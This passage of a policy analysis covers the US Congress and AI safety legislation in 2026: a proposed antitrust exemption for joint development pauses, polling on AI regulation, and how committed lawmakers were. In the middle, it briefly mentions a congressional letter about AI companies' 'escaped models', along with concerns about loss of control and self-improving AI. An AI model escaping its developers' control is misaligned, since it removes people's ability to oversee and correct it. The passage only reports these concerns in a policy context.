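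Banks and Schiff played down the part of their bill most relevant to catastrophic risk, which suggests they were not seeking credit for confronting it. Their framing may have been meant to build a coalition. Google, the Heritage Foundation (a conservative think tank), Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund all endorsed the bill, and few other AI proposals had support from such different organizations.

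Members also tried to put the exemption into the annual defense bill. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed a version in June, five weeks before the Senate bill. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have required notice to the Federal Trade Commission as well as the Justice Department. It was also narrower, because it would have protected exchanges of information and assistance about a joint delay, while the Senate bill expressly protects the agreement to delay.

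Supporters got further in the Senate, where they had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). By December 5, no exemption had become law, and congressional leaders had not announced that the final bill would contain one. The separate Senate bill went to the Judiciary Committee, and PolicySoup's *S. 5105* shows no further progress.

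The administration's attitude was one obstacle. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect established companies from new competitors. The worry is reasonable, because the companies best placed to agree on a pause are those already in the lead. The Schiff-Banks bill was narrower than what the companies reportedly wanted, but an official who distrusted their motives would probably dislike both.

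Supporters could answer that the legal obstacle already discouraged useful cooperation. Just Security noted that companies can ask the government whether a joint project is legal, but that an answer often takes months. Six large developers share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but SpaceXAI and smaller companies are not members.

The exemption would be a weak substitute for regulation because it would permit a pause but require nothing, so a single company that refused to join could make the others give up. Its supporters still made an impressive effort. They wrote a detailed text, found allies in both parties and tried to attach it to a must-pass bill, a step that the sponsors of the five proposals in the table do not seem to have attempted.

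### What voters wanted, and how much it mattered to them

Most Americans say they favor rules for AI. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked people whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or let AI develop as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Among Democrats, 88% chose the rules, as did 79% of Republicans and 79% of independents.

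Few American polls show broader agreement than that, but the question was easy to agree with. It mentions data security, which nearly everyone wants, and "rules" could mean anything from publishing a report to S. 2938's compulsory testing. The only drawback it mentions is slower development. Support would probably be lower if it also mentioned falling behind China or higher prices.

The Pew Research Center asks a broader question, whether people are more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Hickok and Rotenberg reported that the concerned share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while only 9% were more excited. In 2025, Pew found almost no difference between the parties on this question. By September 2026, it was reporting that Democrats had become more worried than Republicans about AI and its effect on jobs.

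The parties differ more on whether to trust the government to regulate AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans had at least some trust in the United States to do so effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A Democratic voter could therefore want strict rules but not want Trump's Commerce Department to write them, a view also common among Democrats in Congress.

Polls taken at the 2026 election seem to contradict each other on how much AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority of voters had called data centers a top issue. But when the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%, according to its founder, Brent Buchanan (cited in Mills,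 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

Both results can be right, because the questions differ. Voters can call the cost of living, immigration, health care and AI all major factors, but most will name something other than AI when asked what decided their vote. For a member deciding how to spend limited time, Cygnal's figure is probably the better guide. NBC also asked about AI and data centers together, so some of its 56% must have been thinking of electricity bills. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data center in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found big majorities against data centers.

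None of these questions concerned catastrophic risk. At the panel Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" and felt that the world was slipping out of their control. Cygnal's respondents did include AI companies and data centers, along with health insurers and drug companies, among the industries that Democrats should crack down on. A member of Congress could satisfy much of that demand by opposing a data center, without taking a position on loss of control over AI.

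The defeated candidates are weak evidence too. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from AI skeptic to AI booster, and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. That would be striking if few House Republicans were boosters, but if most were, any group of losing Republicans would be expected to have a similar share, especially in a bad year for the party.

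### A committed few and a mildly favorable many

The best argument that the interest was symbolic is how few members went as far as sponsoring a bill. S. 2938, FRONTIER and the Kill Switch Act together had at most 11 sponsors, or 2% of Congress, counting the Kill Switch Act's sponsors as of its introduction. In August, 29 House Democrats signed a letter asking AI companies about their escaped models, but only three Democrats sponsored FRONTIER. Some of the others objected to its preemption clause, but that would not explain why they didn't sponsor the Kill Switch Act, which had no such clause.

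Members also kept starting new efforts when finished bills were available. In September, a year after Hawley introduced S. 2938, Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, founded a caucus for small AI businesses. Solender reported that one of its goals was to begin work on a federal framework. John Hickenlooper was open about the electoral benefit in his November letter about the Senate leadership contest, writing that a select committee on AI would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust".

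Hickenlooper's letter also shows why a political motive doesn't settle whether the interest was substantive. His office published it after the election, when he was pressing his own party's leaders to commit to outside evaluation of AI models and to consider banning AI systems that improve themselves. Members often pursue a policy both because they think it is right and because they expect it to be popular. Mayhew's theory explains what helps members win reelection, but senators can have other goals too.

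The case that the interest was substantive is strongest for certain members, whose choices symbolic motives poorly explain. Obernolte, Trahan, Hawley and Blumenthal took up catastrophic AI risk before most voters had heard of it, when data centers and child safety were more popular causes and better ways to win votes. Trahan and Hawley each went against their own party's leaders. Amy Klobuchar negotiated for months without producing a published bill, and Banks and Schiff worked on a clause that they hardly advertised.

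Most other members probably mildly favored some kind of safety rule. In Newsweek's ratings, the average Republican and the average Democrat were close on AI safety and on regulation, and far apart only on data centers. But averages can hide large differences between members. In *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, Touchberry (2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map", even within their own parties. A member with a moderate score might vote for FRONTIER but is unlikely to call in a favor for it, or to sign a discharge petition against the Speaker.

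Mild support of this kind gives leaders little reason to schedule a bill, because few colleagues or voters would be angry if they didn't. It could still be enough to pass a bill that reaches the floor. The House approved the Take It Down Act almost unanimously, though most of the members who voted for it probably did little to advance it. They only had to vote for a bill that Cruz, Klobuchar and the Trumps had already pushed onto the floor.
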